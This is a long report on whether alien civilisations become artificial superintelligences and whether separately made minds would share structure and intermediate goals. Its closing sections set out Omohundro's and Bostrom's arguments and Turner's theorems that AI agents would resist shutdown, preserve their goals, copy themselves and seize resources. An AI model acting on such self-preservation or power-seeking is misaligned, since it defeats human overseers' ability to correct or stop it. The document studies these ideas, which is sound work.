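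Their result depends on how far the range for the origin of life extends towards zero, which nobody can measure. Baak and Snoek, who count our own existence as evidence, would discard much of the low end. In *Where is everybody?*, the AI model Claude (2026) put the chance that we are alone in the Milky Way, with nobody on the way from another galaxy, at 73 per cent. The assumptions behind other well-known views gave results from 13 to 94 per cent. I would not rely on any one of these figures, but they make it hard to dismiss the possibility that the Galaxy has never had another civilisation.

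### Intelligence without fire

Intelligent animals may never build machines. Octopuses show that intelligence can evolve under water, but fire cannot burn there. A species confined to a planet covered by ocean, or to a sea beneath the ice of a moon, could not smelt ore or bake clay the way people did.

A civilisation on dry land may still lack the oxygen it needs to develop technology. Balbi and Frank argue in *The Oxygen Bottleneck for Technospheres* (2023) that radio technology depends on metallurgy, which depends on heat from burning fuel, and that fuel needs air with about 18 per cent oxygen to catch fire and keep burning in the open. The Earth's air has 21 per cent. People can live permanently with about 11 or 12 per cent, so creatures like us could breathe comfortably in air where they could never light an open fire. The Earth's oxygen level probably passed both thresholds at around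 the same time, but another planet's might stay between them for a billion years.

The argument rules out the human way of getting metal on such planets, but not every other way. Some metals occur in pure form, volcanoes supply heat, and a species might eventually learn to concentrate oxygen or breed organisms that could replace furnaces. Nobody knows whether any of these could lead to a computer. Progress would probably be slow, since humans learned much of their early chemistry by heating things.

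Species of this kind would not appear in the Drake equation, which includes only detectable civilisations, so they cannot lower the share of civilisations that are artificial. But they could undermine Dick's claim that most intelligence in the universe has passed to machines. If oceans full of clever animals are common and last for hundreds of millions of years, most intelligence could be biological even if nearly every civilisation with a radio telescope is artificial.

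### Technology may level off

A species with fire and metal might still reach a limit to its technology. Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, proposes "radical mundanity", the idea that the Galaxy holds a modest number of civilisations, somewhat ahead of us, and that none of them ever makes another leap comparable to harnessing electricity. He suggests about 100,000, a figure he admits is somewhat arbitrary. As signs that we may be nearing the limit, he mentions research suggesting that papers and patents have become less disruptive, the slowing of Moore's law, and the fall in energy use per American since 1979.

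Corbet also needs to explain why none of the 100,000 civilisations has filled the Galaxy with probes, and his explanation is boredom and fear. In his model, a civilisation whose probes advance at a thousandth of the speed of light meets its hundredth neighbour after about two million years. By then it has found that the others are all much like itself, and concludes that meeting another is not worth the risk of its own probes turning on it. He concedes that this may be the weakest part of his argument, because every civilisation has to lose interest. A single alien beacon, or a relic in the solar system, would refute him.

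The astronomer Michael Garrett, a former director of the Jodrell Bank Centre for Astrophysics, objected in The NOISE's *Looking at the facts* (2026) that the idea "projects a very human-like apathy on to the rest of the cosmos". This is a fair objection to the claim that civilisations get bored, but it does not answer Corbet's argument that if science allows only so much control over matter, the limit applies to everyone, whatever their temperament.

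Garrett (2025) argues in *Blink and you'll miss it* that a civilisation's overall capability can keep growing exponentially even though a single technology usually follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then fast, then hardly at all. Overall capability is the sum of many such curves, and as one flattens another takes off. Garrett expects AI to steepen all the curves at once because it speeds up research in every field. He accepts that physical limits must eventually stop this growth. They would have to stop it quite soon by astronomical standards. If humanity's power use doubled every 25 years, the pace Garrett assumes for technology in the late twentieth century, it would match the Sun's output in about 1,100 years.

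Both astronomers therefore expect a plateau but disagree about its height. What matters here is whether superintelligence lies above or below it. Corbet's evidence mostly concerns energy and engineering, and a mind may need little of either. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics permits human-level thought at very low power, and it would be odd if evolution had happened to reach the limit of what physics permits. Corbet wrote in 2025 that AI systems appeared far from general intelligence, but that view is much harder to maintain now that some forecasters expect machines to replace the best AI researchers in 2027. In his own account, civilisations even fear what their intelligent probes might do. A mundane galaxy could be full of superintelligent machines that never built anything large enough for us to see.

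### Refusing to build, or dying out first

A species able to build superintelligence may decide against it. In *SETI's blind spot*, Garrett (2026) allows that civilisations may hold their technology at a chosen level for cultural, political or environmental reasons. But Dick argues that a society which holds back will fall behind its rivals. On Earth, bans have tended to hold where breaking them brought little advantage. No country is known to have cloned a person, for example, but superintelligence might offer a military advantage that cloning does not.

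Even if a whole planet agreed to ban superintelligence, rivals at other stars could, over long periods, renew the pressure to build it. If Corbet's 100,000 civilisations were spread evenly through the Galaxy, neighbours would be about 470 light-years apart, and probes at his assumed speed would cross that distance in under half a million years. A species that kept the ban would then be safe only while its neighbours did not expand. If civilisations are as rare as Sandberg and colleagues think quite possible, it would have no neighbours and could keep the ban for as long as it liked.

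I think it is plausible that some species would choose restraint, but unlikely that nearly all would. Sandberg and colleagues make a similar point about theories in which civilisations destroy themselves before anyone notices them. Even if 99 per cent did, that would do little to explain why we see no sign of aliens, and we do not understand our own society well enough to say what almost every alien society would do.

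Other species might want a successor but die out before they finish it. War, natural disasters and AI are the familiar causes, though AI might leave a successor behind. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, proposes that prosperous species die out because they stop having enough children. Women had an average of 5.3 children in 1963 and 2.2 in 2023, and a population needs about 2.1 to replace itself. Dougan expects the average to settle near 1.35. Each generation would then be $1.35/2.1$, or 64 per cent, the size of the one before, and the population would fall by a factor of ten about every 150 years. In his model, 10 million people are left in 2549 and 10,000 in 3002.

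He thinks the same would happen to aliens, for four reasons. A species that builds a civilisation has no predators and so needs few young. Medicine keeps those young alive, contraception lets parents choose how many to have, and a comfortable life offers them other things to do.

The arithmetic is sound if the birth rate stays at 1.35 in every group for nine centuries, which is hard to believe. Suppose 1 per cent of a population of ten billion belongs to communities that average 2.5 children, and those children stay in the communities. In thirty generations, or about 900 years, those 100 million people would have 19 billion descendants. Natural selection has a similar effect on any planet, because it favours whoever leaves more offspring. A species can also have few young without dying out, as whales and apes have done for millions of years.

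Even if Dougan is right about birth rates, the decline would take centuries, and Shostak expects a civilisation to develop AI within a century or two of inventing radio. A shrinking species would have time to build machines and a strong reason to do so, because it would have fewer workers. Dougan accepts this, and asks why we do not then see the machines of extinct species colonising the Galaxy. He answers that machines never become conscious, and that they remain tools which stop when the last of their owners dies.

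The absence of visible machine colonists does not show that machines would lack consciousness, because spreading does not require it. Grass and bacteria spread across continents. A self-replicating probe has to navigate, mine and copy itself, and nobody has shown that any of these tasks needs inner experience. Such a probe could also carry on after its makers died out. The absence of colonists therefore counts equally against conscious and unconscious ones, and we cannot infer from it which kind machines would be. Nor does consciousness make a being colonise, since most people never do. A simpler explanation may be that no other species survived long enough to build such machines.

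### Machines may not be the last stage

The astrobiologist Caleb Scharf has suggested that a civilisation that becomes artificial might later return to biological form. Living things repair themselves, run at ordinary temperatures and make copies of themselves from air, water and dirt. A superintelligence that wanted those properties could design organisms that had them.

Such organisms would still be postbiological, because their bodies and brains would be designed. Scharf's suggestion therefore weakens the claim that the oldest minds are machines, but hardly affects the claim that they are artificial. The difference between designed and naturally evolved organisms would begin to fade only if the new creatures bred and evolved for millions of years. If civilisations alternated between biological and machine forms, spending equal time in each, about half of the old ones would be made of biological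 materials at any given time. There is no evidence about whether any of this happens. The suggestion mainly shows that nobody has given a reason why the change from biology to machines should be permanent.

A more general complaint is that the idea of a postbiological universe projects our own era onto the cosmos. Djorgovski (2025), in *Imagining the Alien*, finds that people have nearly always pictured the inhabitants of the heavens as resembling themselves. Gods had the same technology as their worshippers. The astronomer Percival Lowell mapped what he took to be giant irrigation canals on Mars. When radio was new, Tesla, Edison and Marconi all thought they had picked up signals from Mars, at frequencies that we now know cannot pass through the Earth's upper atmosphere. AI now attracts the same fears, and Djorgovski calls it "the new Martians".

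This pattern is a reason to be wary of treating machine aliens as obvious. MacGowan and Ordway proposed them in the 1960s, when computers were new, and belief in them has grown with the computer industry. The idea could still be right, even if fashion explains why people took it up. Djorgovski himself expects AI to surpass human intelligence, thinks the same may have happened elsewhere, and hopes that AI will teach us what to look for.

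The complaint also applies to nearly everyone in this debate. Garrett accuses Corbet of projecting human apathy, while his own picture of runaway progress looks a lot like the 2020s. Dougan treats a recent fall in human birth rates as a law for all species, and defends himself by noting that theories of alien nuclear war do the same. We can reasonably trust each argument less the more it depends on the present. Dick's boundaries of 100 and 1,000 years depend on it almost entirely, while the great age of many stars does not depend on it at all.

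### Which objections count against the claim

Some of the objections affect the artificial share by changing the chance $p$ of making a successor, the successor's lifetime $T$ or the length $B$ of the biological phase. Others affect only the rate $r$ at which civilisations appear, which cancels out of the formula for the share.

| Objection | What it changes | Artificial share of civilisations |
|---|---|---|
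| Hard steps, or a rare origin of life | Lowers $r$ | Unchanged |
| Ocean worlds and low oxygen | Lowers $r$ | Unchanged |
| A ceiling below superintelligence | Brings $p$ close to zero | Close to zero |
| Deliberate restraint | Lowers $p$, and raises $B$ if the species survives | May fall a long way |
| Dying out before building a successor | Lowers $p$, and usually $B$ too | Falls slightly |
| A return to biological form | Shortens $T$ for machines | Falls, unless designed organisms count as artificial |
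| Projection | Our confidence in every estimate | Less certain |

Carter, Sandberg and colleagues, and Balbi and Frank all make arguments about how many civilisations exist. Those arguments could all be correct without making a given civilisation less likely to produce artificial superintelligence.

Restraint and extinction both lower $p$, the chance that a civilisation produces an artificial successor, but they have different effects on the share of existing civilisations that are artificial. Suppose that 99 out of 100 species fail to make a successor, and that the one successor lasts a billion years. If the other 99 species die out after about a thousand years, 99.99 per cent of the civilisations that exist at any moment are artificial. If they instead choose not to build a successor and survive for a billion years, the figure is 1 per cent.

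## The case that separate minds would share a structure

Artificial minds produced by separate civilisations would have no ancestor, language or maker in common, but they would exist in the same universe. Every mind has limited time, space and materials to think with. Some researchers believe there are so few good ways of thinking within those limits that separate minds would end up using many of the same ones. Structure here means how a mind represents the world and works through problems. It does not include the mind's goals, because minds with the same structure can have different goals, as when two copies of a chess program play on opposite sides.

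### Minsky's argument from economy and simplicity

In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky argued that people and aliens could converse if both cooperated, because they would think in similar ways. His economics principle holds that every intelligence must develop symbols for objects, causes and goals, because it needs them to manage its resources. His sparseness principle holds that every evolving intelligence will eventually find certain ideas, such as arithmetic, because they are much simpler than any others that would serve the same purpose.

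The economics principle starts from the difficulty of learning. A scene with 50 features has $2^{50}$ subsets of features, about a quadrillion. An animal that remembered whole scenes would almost never meet the same one twice, so its experience would be useless. If it groups features into objects, it can recognise a familiar part of an unfamiliar scene and apply its whole brain to one part at a time. Causes help in a similar way. Someone who says that $x$ caused $Y$ has picked out, from many features, one that helps to predict which actions lead to $Y$. As for goals, Minsky knew of only one general way to solve a hard problem, to keep replacing it with easier ones. He admitted he could not prove that every intelligence must work like this.

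His evidence for sparseness came from an experiment with Turing machines. A Turing machine is a minimal computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time, following a short table of rules. Any finite table defines a machine, so one can list the machines in order of size and run them. Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow did this for the first few thousand. Some of the machines stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did something more interesting all counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols one longer.

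The search could not go much further because the number of machines grows so fast. In one common format, with two symbols and a rule for halting, there are $(4(n+1))^{2n}$ machines with $n$ internal states, or 64 machines with one state, 20,736 with two and about 17 million with three. Minsky concluded that any process that resembles arithmetic but isn't arithmetic must be so much more complicated that a growing mind would find arithmetic first.

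He also pointed out that nobody can change arithmetic slightly. If 139 equalled 145, then 6 would equal 0, and 4 plus 5 would equal 3. People use systems like this for clocks and codes, but a shepherd could not use one to count a large flock.

The experiment is less conclusive than it looks, because simplicity depends partly on notation. A process that takes a few rules in Turing's format might take many in another. A theorem from the 1960s limits how much this matters. Let $K_U(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that produces $x$ in a general-purpose notation $U$. For any other such notation $V$ there is a constant $c$ such that, for every $x$,

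$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c$$

The constant is the length of a program that translates between the two notations. This length hardly matters for long programs, but it could easily exceed the length of the tiny machines in this search. The result would be more convincing if counting also came first in several very different notations.

Simple programs led the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram to a different view. His *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology* argues that a planet's weather is computationally as sophisticated as anything on Earth, and so counts as an "alien intelligence" quite unlike ours. Minsky had already answered a similar point about coral reefs, which are bigger than the pyramids. He used "intelligence" to mean the ability to solve new, hard problems quickly, which coral animals lack. His definition suits this report better because the question is about minds that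 could build computers, which weather cannot do.

Minsky called his own arguments "very weak". He thought they might apply only to the early stages of mental evolution, when beings still care about survival, communication and control of the physical world. A machine a billion years old may be far beyond that stage. He also accepted that sparseness must fail at some point, because complicated things can vary in many ways. Separate minds could also share ideas without sharing a design, just as an accountant and a pocket calculator get the same answers to sums but have almost nothing else in common.

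### Rescher's case for a different science

Carl Sagan argued, roughly, that if aliens share our arithmetic and live under the same physical laws, they must also share our science. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher called this the "one world, one science" argument and rejects it in *The Anthropomorphic Character of Human Science*. He argues that aliens who developed a science would study the same world, but they could formulate their results differently, take an interest in different subjects and use different concepts.

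Rescher argues in *Extraterrestrial Science* that science comes from an interaction between nature and the beings who study it, and that only nature is the same everywhere. The physical, biological and social traits of those beings are crucial to the science they produce. He compares the science of remote aliens to the science of our own remote future, which we could not understand now.

Freitas, for example, asks what laws Newton might have found if he had started from geology instead of astronomy, as he did. Perhaps heat and diffusion would have come before motion and gravity. A species living under permanent cloud, or beneath the ice of a moon, might well discover physics in that order.

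It is less clear that the two routes would stay different. In 1925 and 1926 physicists invented two versions of quantum mechanics, one using matrices and the other using waves. The versions looked so different that many physicists took them for rival theories, until Erwin Schrödinger and others showed that they give the same predictions. Two sciences that both predict how electrons behave in a transistor must agree about a great deal, even if they are expressed in very different terms.

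A species might also never develop science. Literary Hub's *What If Aliens Don't Actually Do Science?* describes how, for thousands of years, artisans experimented without knowing why their methods worked, while philosophers looked for underlying rules without testing them. But a species without science would be unlikely to build computers, so it would not leave machine successors. Species that do build artificial minds would be unusually scientific, so we can expect more agreement among them than among intelligent species in general.

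Rescher and Minsky disagree less than they seem to, because Minsky was writing about the simplest ideas a mind can have and Rescher about elaborate theories. They differ over where the agreement between separate minds stops, and nobody has found a way to measure that. Machine successors could narrow the gap Rescher describes, since they could give themselves new senses and would not be limited to the bodies their makers evolved.

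### Machines modelled on their makers

In *Alien minds*, Schneider (2015) thinks we can say something concrete about how superintelligent aliens would think. She concentrates on "biologically inspired superintelligent aliens", machine minds that began as imitations of a biological brain. She expects this type to be common because copying a working brain is probably quicker than building a mind from nothing.

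The blog Conscious Entities lists five things she expects of them:

- We could learn how such a machine thinks by studying the brains of the species that made it.
- It may have viewpoint-invariant representations, meaning that it recognises an object from any angle.
- Its thoughts will be combinatorial and recursive, like sentences, which build new meanings from reusable parts and can contain other sentences.
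- It may have one or more global workspaces. In some theories of the human mind, a global workspace is a central store that makes information available to many specialised processes at once.
- We could understand its thinking by breaking it down into parts with separate functions.

The blogger thinks the items on viewpoint and combination tell us little, since a machine that lacked either would hardly be very bright. But that also makes them the safest predictions on the list, because if every capable mind needs a feature, every capable machine will have it, whatever brain its makers had. In *Conceptual-Linguistic Superintelligence*, Jilk (2017) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, that an AI could not keep improving itself in an uncontrolled intelligence explosion without a faculty for concepts and language that works much like ours.

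The human brain may be less sentence-like than this suggests. In *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, Piccinini argues that what we know about neurons rules out Jerry Fodor's classical 1975 theory of an inner language, though he thinks the evidence supports a looser version. So even if alien machines combine ideas as freely as we do, the underlying mechanism could be quite different.

If a global workspace is a peculiarity of brains like ours, only the machines of species with similar brains would inherit it. Copying makes a machine resemble its own makers, so it makes machines from different planets resemble one another only as far as their makers' brains were already alike.

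Earth's history gives the copying premise some support. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) traces artificial neural networks back to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as a logic device that is either on or off. But engineers took very little from the brain after that. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was not based on brain anatomy, and the usual method of training a network adjusts its connections in a way that real neurons probably do not. If other species borrowed as loosely as we did, we could infer little about their machines from their brains.

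Schneider also doubts that the resemblance would last. She warns in Nautilus that self-improving machines could quickly change into something unrecognisable. Some might choose to keep the kind of mind they started with, which she calls placing a "design ceiling" on themselves. The oldest machines have had the most time to change, so her five expectations are most reliable for young successors, which we are least likely to meet.

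### Convergence in animals

Evolution on Earth offers some evidence about whether alien brains would resemble ours. In 1977 the biologists Luitfried von Salvini-Plawen and Ernst Mayr estimated that light-sensing organs had evolved at least 40 separate times. Octopuses and vertebrates both have eyes like cameras, with a lens that throws an image onto a retina, but their last common ancestor lived more than 500 million years ago and had at most simple light-sensitive patches. Differences in wiring show that the two eyes evolved separately. Our nerve fibres run in front of the retina and leave a blind spot where they pass through it, while an octopus's run behind the retina and leave none. Optics allows only a few ways to form a sharp image, and the same one evolved more than once.

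Intelligence offers fewer examples of convergent evolution. Some crows make tools, as chimpanzees do, and octopuses can learn to open jars. But crows lack the six-layered cortex that mammals have, and most of an octopus's roughly 500 million neurons are in its arms. So clever behaviour has evolved in several lineages with different brain layouts.

Two studies published in *Science* in February 2025 compared birds and mammals in the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, which includes the cortex in mammals. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues followed the growth of sensory circuits in chicks, geckos and mice. They found that circuits doing much the same job in birds and mammals are made of neurons that come from different regions of the embryo and form at different times. Zaremba and colleagues compared cell types. They found that birds share most of their inhibitory neurons, which quieten other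 neurons, with mammals and reptiles, but that the excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, have diverged outside the hippocampus. Birds and mammals therefore seem to have evolved similar circuits separately, though partly from the same inherited components.

The philosopher Russell Powell explains in *Contingency and Convergence* (2020) why the inherited components matter. Two lineages may evolve the same trait because they inherited the same developmental machinery, which tends to produce it. Or they may evolve it from unrelated machinery because the problem has few good solutions. Only the second kind of convergence is good evidence about aliens, who would face the same problems but would not have inherited our machinery.

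By this standard even eyes are a mixed case. Mice, flies and squid all use versions of one gene, *Pax6*, to build their eyes, and when biologists switched on the mouse version in other parts of a fly's body, the fly grew extra fly eyes there. All three animals also detect light with related proteins. Crows and primates inherited much more from their common ancestor, including a forebrain. Octopuses are the best case for independent intelligence, but they inherited their nerve cells from an ancestor they share with crows and primates. Some biologists think that comb jellies, a group of simple sea animals, evolved nerve cells separately, but comb jellies show no behaviour we would call intelligent.

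### Convergence in AI systems

AI systems allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can read their internal states. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, which we can think of as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Inputs that the network treats as similar usually lie close together. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, these arrangements of points converge on a single statistical model of reality. They named the idea after Plato, who thought that what we perceive is the shadow of a more fundamental world.

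To compare two networks, they gave both the same $n$ items and found each item's $k$ nearest neighbours in each network. If $c_i$ is the number of neighbours of item $i$ that the two networks have in common, the score is the average share in common:

$$S = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \cdots + c_n}{nk}$$

A score of 1 means the two networks agree on every neighbour. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more alike. Huh and colleagues then compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its arrangement of the captions matched the vision models' arrangement of the pictures.

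The match was still far from perfect. The highest score was about 0.16, which means that the networks agreed on fewer than two neighbours out of ten. With 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours each, the set-up used in later tests of the result, two unrelated networks would score about 0.01 by chance, so 0.16 is about sixteen times the chance score.

Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for convergence. The more tasks a network must do, the fewer representations work for all of them. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, which limits how much they can differ. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) adds a theoretical argument that solving enough varied tasks forces a network towards a shared representation, even when it has little energy or computing power. This is close to Minsky's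 view that a mind's problems and limits largely determine how it thinks.

They also prove a result for an idealised world. Imagine a network that learns to judge whether two observations, $a$ and $b$, tend to occur close together in time. The best such network arranges its points so that the similarity between $a$ and $b$ equals, up to a constant,

$$\log\frac{P(a\mid b)}{P(a)}$$

which measures how much more likely $a$ becomes once $b$ has occurred. If every event in the world produces exactly one picture and exactly one description, and no two events produce the same ones, these probabilities are the same for pictures as for words. A network trained on either would then learn the same arrangement.

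Real senses lose information, and different senses lose different parts of it. A caption cannot fully convey a total solar eclipse, for example, and it is hard to express a belief in free speech with a picture. Aliens might sense electric fields or polarised light and be unable to see what we see. In that case the theorem would not apply, and their machines might agree with ours only about what both kinds of sense can detect.

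### What later tests found

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. Several common measures give higher scores to wider networks, even when the networks are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which favours deeper networks because more layers give more chances of a high score by luck. To correct for both problems, Gröger, Wen and Brbić shuffled the pairs so that pictures no longer went with their captions, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled pairs produced.

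After this correction, measures of the overall arrangement no longer rose steadily with capability. The correlation between one of these measures and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

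This conclusion may be too narrow. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the earlier tests compared neighbours at short range but distances at long range. Its own long-range test finds, for each network, the shortest set of links that joins all the points, then counts how many links two networks share, ignoring the links' lengths. After the same correction, agreement on these links also tended to rise with capability. When the lengths had to match as well, the agreement weakened and the rise flattened out.

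*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) tested whether the agreement holds in larger collections. When the number of items grew from 1,024 to millions, vision and language models agreed much less about an item's few nearest neighbours, but their agreement about the nearest 1% of the collection remained stable. A dog's nearest neighbour in a small collection may be the only other dog. When there are thousands of dogs, the models mostly disagree about which is most similar. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) similarly found much stronger agreement about how clusters of items relate to one another than about the items inside a cluster.

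How
 closely models agree also depends on their inputs. In *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026), vision and language models agreed up to twice as well on pictures that different vision models already represented alike. *Time Series, Vision, and Language* (2026) added sequences of measurements over time, which matched pictures and text only partially, even after training meant to align them. An alien's data might be much less like the data our machines usually handle than a sequence of measurements is.

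*Back into Plato's Cave* reports that newer, stronger language models have not continued the earlier trend of representing the world more and more as vision models do. This may be the most important finding for predictions about superintelligence. Separate networks have clearly learned some of the same broad categories, but there is no good evidence that much more capable ones would represent the world in the same way.

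### Why these systems are not separate origins

All of these AI systems come from one planet and one species. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to build machines that think like people, and that designs succeed partly because they happen to suit existing chips. People also chose what to photograph and wrote the captions, so pictures and text both reflect what people notice.

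Human influence affects even one of their own experiments. They found that networks arrange colours in much the same way whether they learn them from photographs or from text, and that this arrangement resembles the one people perceive. But engineers design cameras to record colour in a way that suits the three kinds of colour receptor in the human eye, so a photograph already partly reflects human colour vision before any network is trained on it.

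Comparing networks with brains does not solve the problem. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that if brains share the same representation of reality, larger and more broadly trained models should match brain recordings more closely. But a language model learns from text that human brains produced, so a close match could come from that text rather than from reality.

| Pair of minds | What they share besides the physical world |
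|---|---|
| Two language models | Human text, similar designs and similar chips |
| A language model and a vision model | Human choices of what to record, similar designs and similar chips |
| A language model and a human brain | Human language and culture |
| A crow and a monkey | An ancestor with a forebrain |
| An octopus and a monkey | An ancestor with nerve cells |
| Machines from two civilisations that never met | Nothing we know of |

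A real test would compare minds like those in the last row, but we have none. Researchers could come closer by training one set of machines on human data and another on raw physical measurements, taken by sensors unlike human senses and not selected or labelled by anyone. An automated search could design the machines from different starting components, so that they did not all descend from one human idea. If the two sets still agreed as well as two ordinary networks do, human data and human designs could not be the main reason they agree.

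As a further check, researchers could train some machines in a simulated world with our physics and others in one with very different laws. If minds are alike because reality shapes them, machines from the same world should resemble one another even when their designs differ, and machines from different worlds should not. If machines with the same design were alike regardless of their world, the likeness would come from the design.

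Any such test also needs a standard for how much agreement to expect. In the interview *Aran Nayebi discusses a NeuroAI update to the Turing test* (Middlebrooks, 2025), the neuroscientist notes that brains vary between individuals of one species, even in the same area and with the same stimulus. Two human brains would therefore score below a perfect 1. If separately made machines matched each other about as well as two people do, that would be strong evidence for a shared structure, even if the score looked low.

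## The case that they would share intermediate goals

Minds that want completely different things may still pursue them in similar ways, an idea researchers call instrumental convergence. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve a final goal. Someone who wants to cure malaria and someone who wants to collect rare stamps can both use money, so we can guess that both will try to get some. If the same reasoning holds for any capable mind, we can predict something about machines whose makers we have never met.

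### Omohundro's chess robot and Bostrom's thesis

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His example, in the transcript of his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, because it couldn't play chess while off. It would also try to copy itself onto other machines and take whatever resources it could, since these would let it play more. Nobody would have to program this behaviour, because it follows from the robot's goal and its ability to work out what would help achieve it.

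*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) objects that a program's goal has meaning only inside the search space its designers gave it, so a chess program could never decide to win by seizing more computers. This is true of programs that consider only moves on a board. But an artificial successor would have to make plans about mines, power supplies and its own hardware, so its search space would include the means of keeping itself running. The case for shared intermediate goals therefore applies only to minds that plan in the physical world.

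*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) turned Omohundro's argument into the general thesis that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental goals, because these would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most adults have good reason to file a tax return, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it.

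### Five goals that serve most others

Bostrom's list starts with self-preservation. An agent with a goal for the future can usually do more to achieve it if the agent still exists. Scientific American gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which has a reason to disable its off switch because it cannot fetch anything once it is switched off. The reasoning fails for an agent that wants to stop existing. It is also weaker for software with many identical copies, since losing one copy does little to hinder the goal.

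An agent also has a reason to keep its final goals unchanged, because it is more likely to act on them later if it still has them. Bostrom considers this more basic than survival for software, which can move between bodies. But changing its goals can sometimes help an agent achieve its original ones. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the example of an agent that gives itself a real desire to retaliate, even at great harm to itself, and then shows this desire to its rivals. The rivals leave it alone, so it achieves its original goals better than it would have without the new desire.

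Better thinking helps with almost any goal, and Omohundro points out that an improvement in how a system learns will benefit everything it does afterwards. He also expects such systems to remove inconsistencies in their preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles for ever, spending money on each trip without ending up better off. But better thinking is not always worth the resources it uses. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for good and then digests part of its own brain.

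Better technology lets an agent get more of what it wants from the same materials and energy. But whether an invention counts as better depends on whose goals we judge it by. Bostrom argues, for example, that the hand-loom weavers who opposed mechanised looms may have understood their own interests well.

Finally, an advanced enough agent could turn matter and energy into almost anything, including computers, backups and defences. Even a mind that cared only about its home planet could use material from elsewhere to protect it. The exception is a mind with a small, urgent task. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow imagines a superintelligence that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. If it stopped to gather resources or develop new technology, the milk would arrive later.

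### Similar means without similar ends

If Bostrom is right, machines that originated separately would tend to protect themselves, keep their goals from being changed, improve their minds and tools, and gather resources. Their final goals could still differ, since he holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. One machine might use its energy to calculate digits of pi and another to count grains of sand.

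He expects biological aliens to have more familiar motives than machines. An evolved creature probably cares about food, injury and offspring, and a social one may care about its reputation, whereas a machine need not value these things for their own sake. The final goals of two machine successors could therefore differ more than those of the species that built them.

Shared instrumental goals could give such minds a reason to fight rather than make them friendly, for example if two of them wanted the energy of the same star. Bostrom adds that we can't predict what an agent will do just from knowing its instrumental goals, because a superintelligence may find ways of pursuing them that no human has thought of.

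### How many goals favour keeping options open

The arguments so far show that certain means are useful for many goals, but not how many. Benson-Tilsen and Soares built an early mathematical model of the question in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) then proved a theorem about what "most" goals favour.

Suppose an agent must choose between staying on and shutting down for good. If it stays on, it can later pick any one of three outcomes. Shutting down leads to a fourth. We know nothing about what the agent wants, so we draw the value it places on each outcome at random, independently and from the same continuous distribution. Each of the four is then equally likely to be its favourite, and the favourite is one of the three in three cases out of four. So three agents in four stay on, although none of them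 values survival for its own sake. If one choice keeps $k$ outcomes open and the other keeps $m$, the share that takes the first is

$$\frac{k}{k+m}$$

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They let a reward function $R$ stand for a goal, so that $R(s)$ is the reward for being in state $s$. $V^*_R(s)$ is the total reward from the best possible plan that starts in $s$, with each later step counting for $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. The power of a state is then an average over possible reward functions:

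$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\right]$$

The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent cannot change where it already is, and the fraction in front converts a total into an average per step. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of $n$ outcomes is worth $n/(n+1)$ on average. An agent that stays on can choose the best of three outcomes, so its power is 3/4. An agent that has shut down has only one outcome, so its power is 1/2.

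Their theorem does not depend on drawing values independently. Any four different values can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and only six of these give shutdown the highest value. Turner and colleagues proved that when one option contains a relabelled copy of everything another offers, at least half of such assignments favour the larger option or leave the two tied. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised the bound to three-quarters for a toy world with the same four outcomes as this example. It also suggested that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best to die at once.

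The theorem covers agents that always choose perfectly in a finite world they can fully observe. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to hold more widely. They conjecture, but have not proved, that such agents would also take resources at the expense of others.

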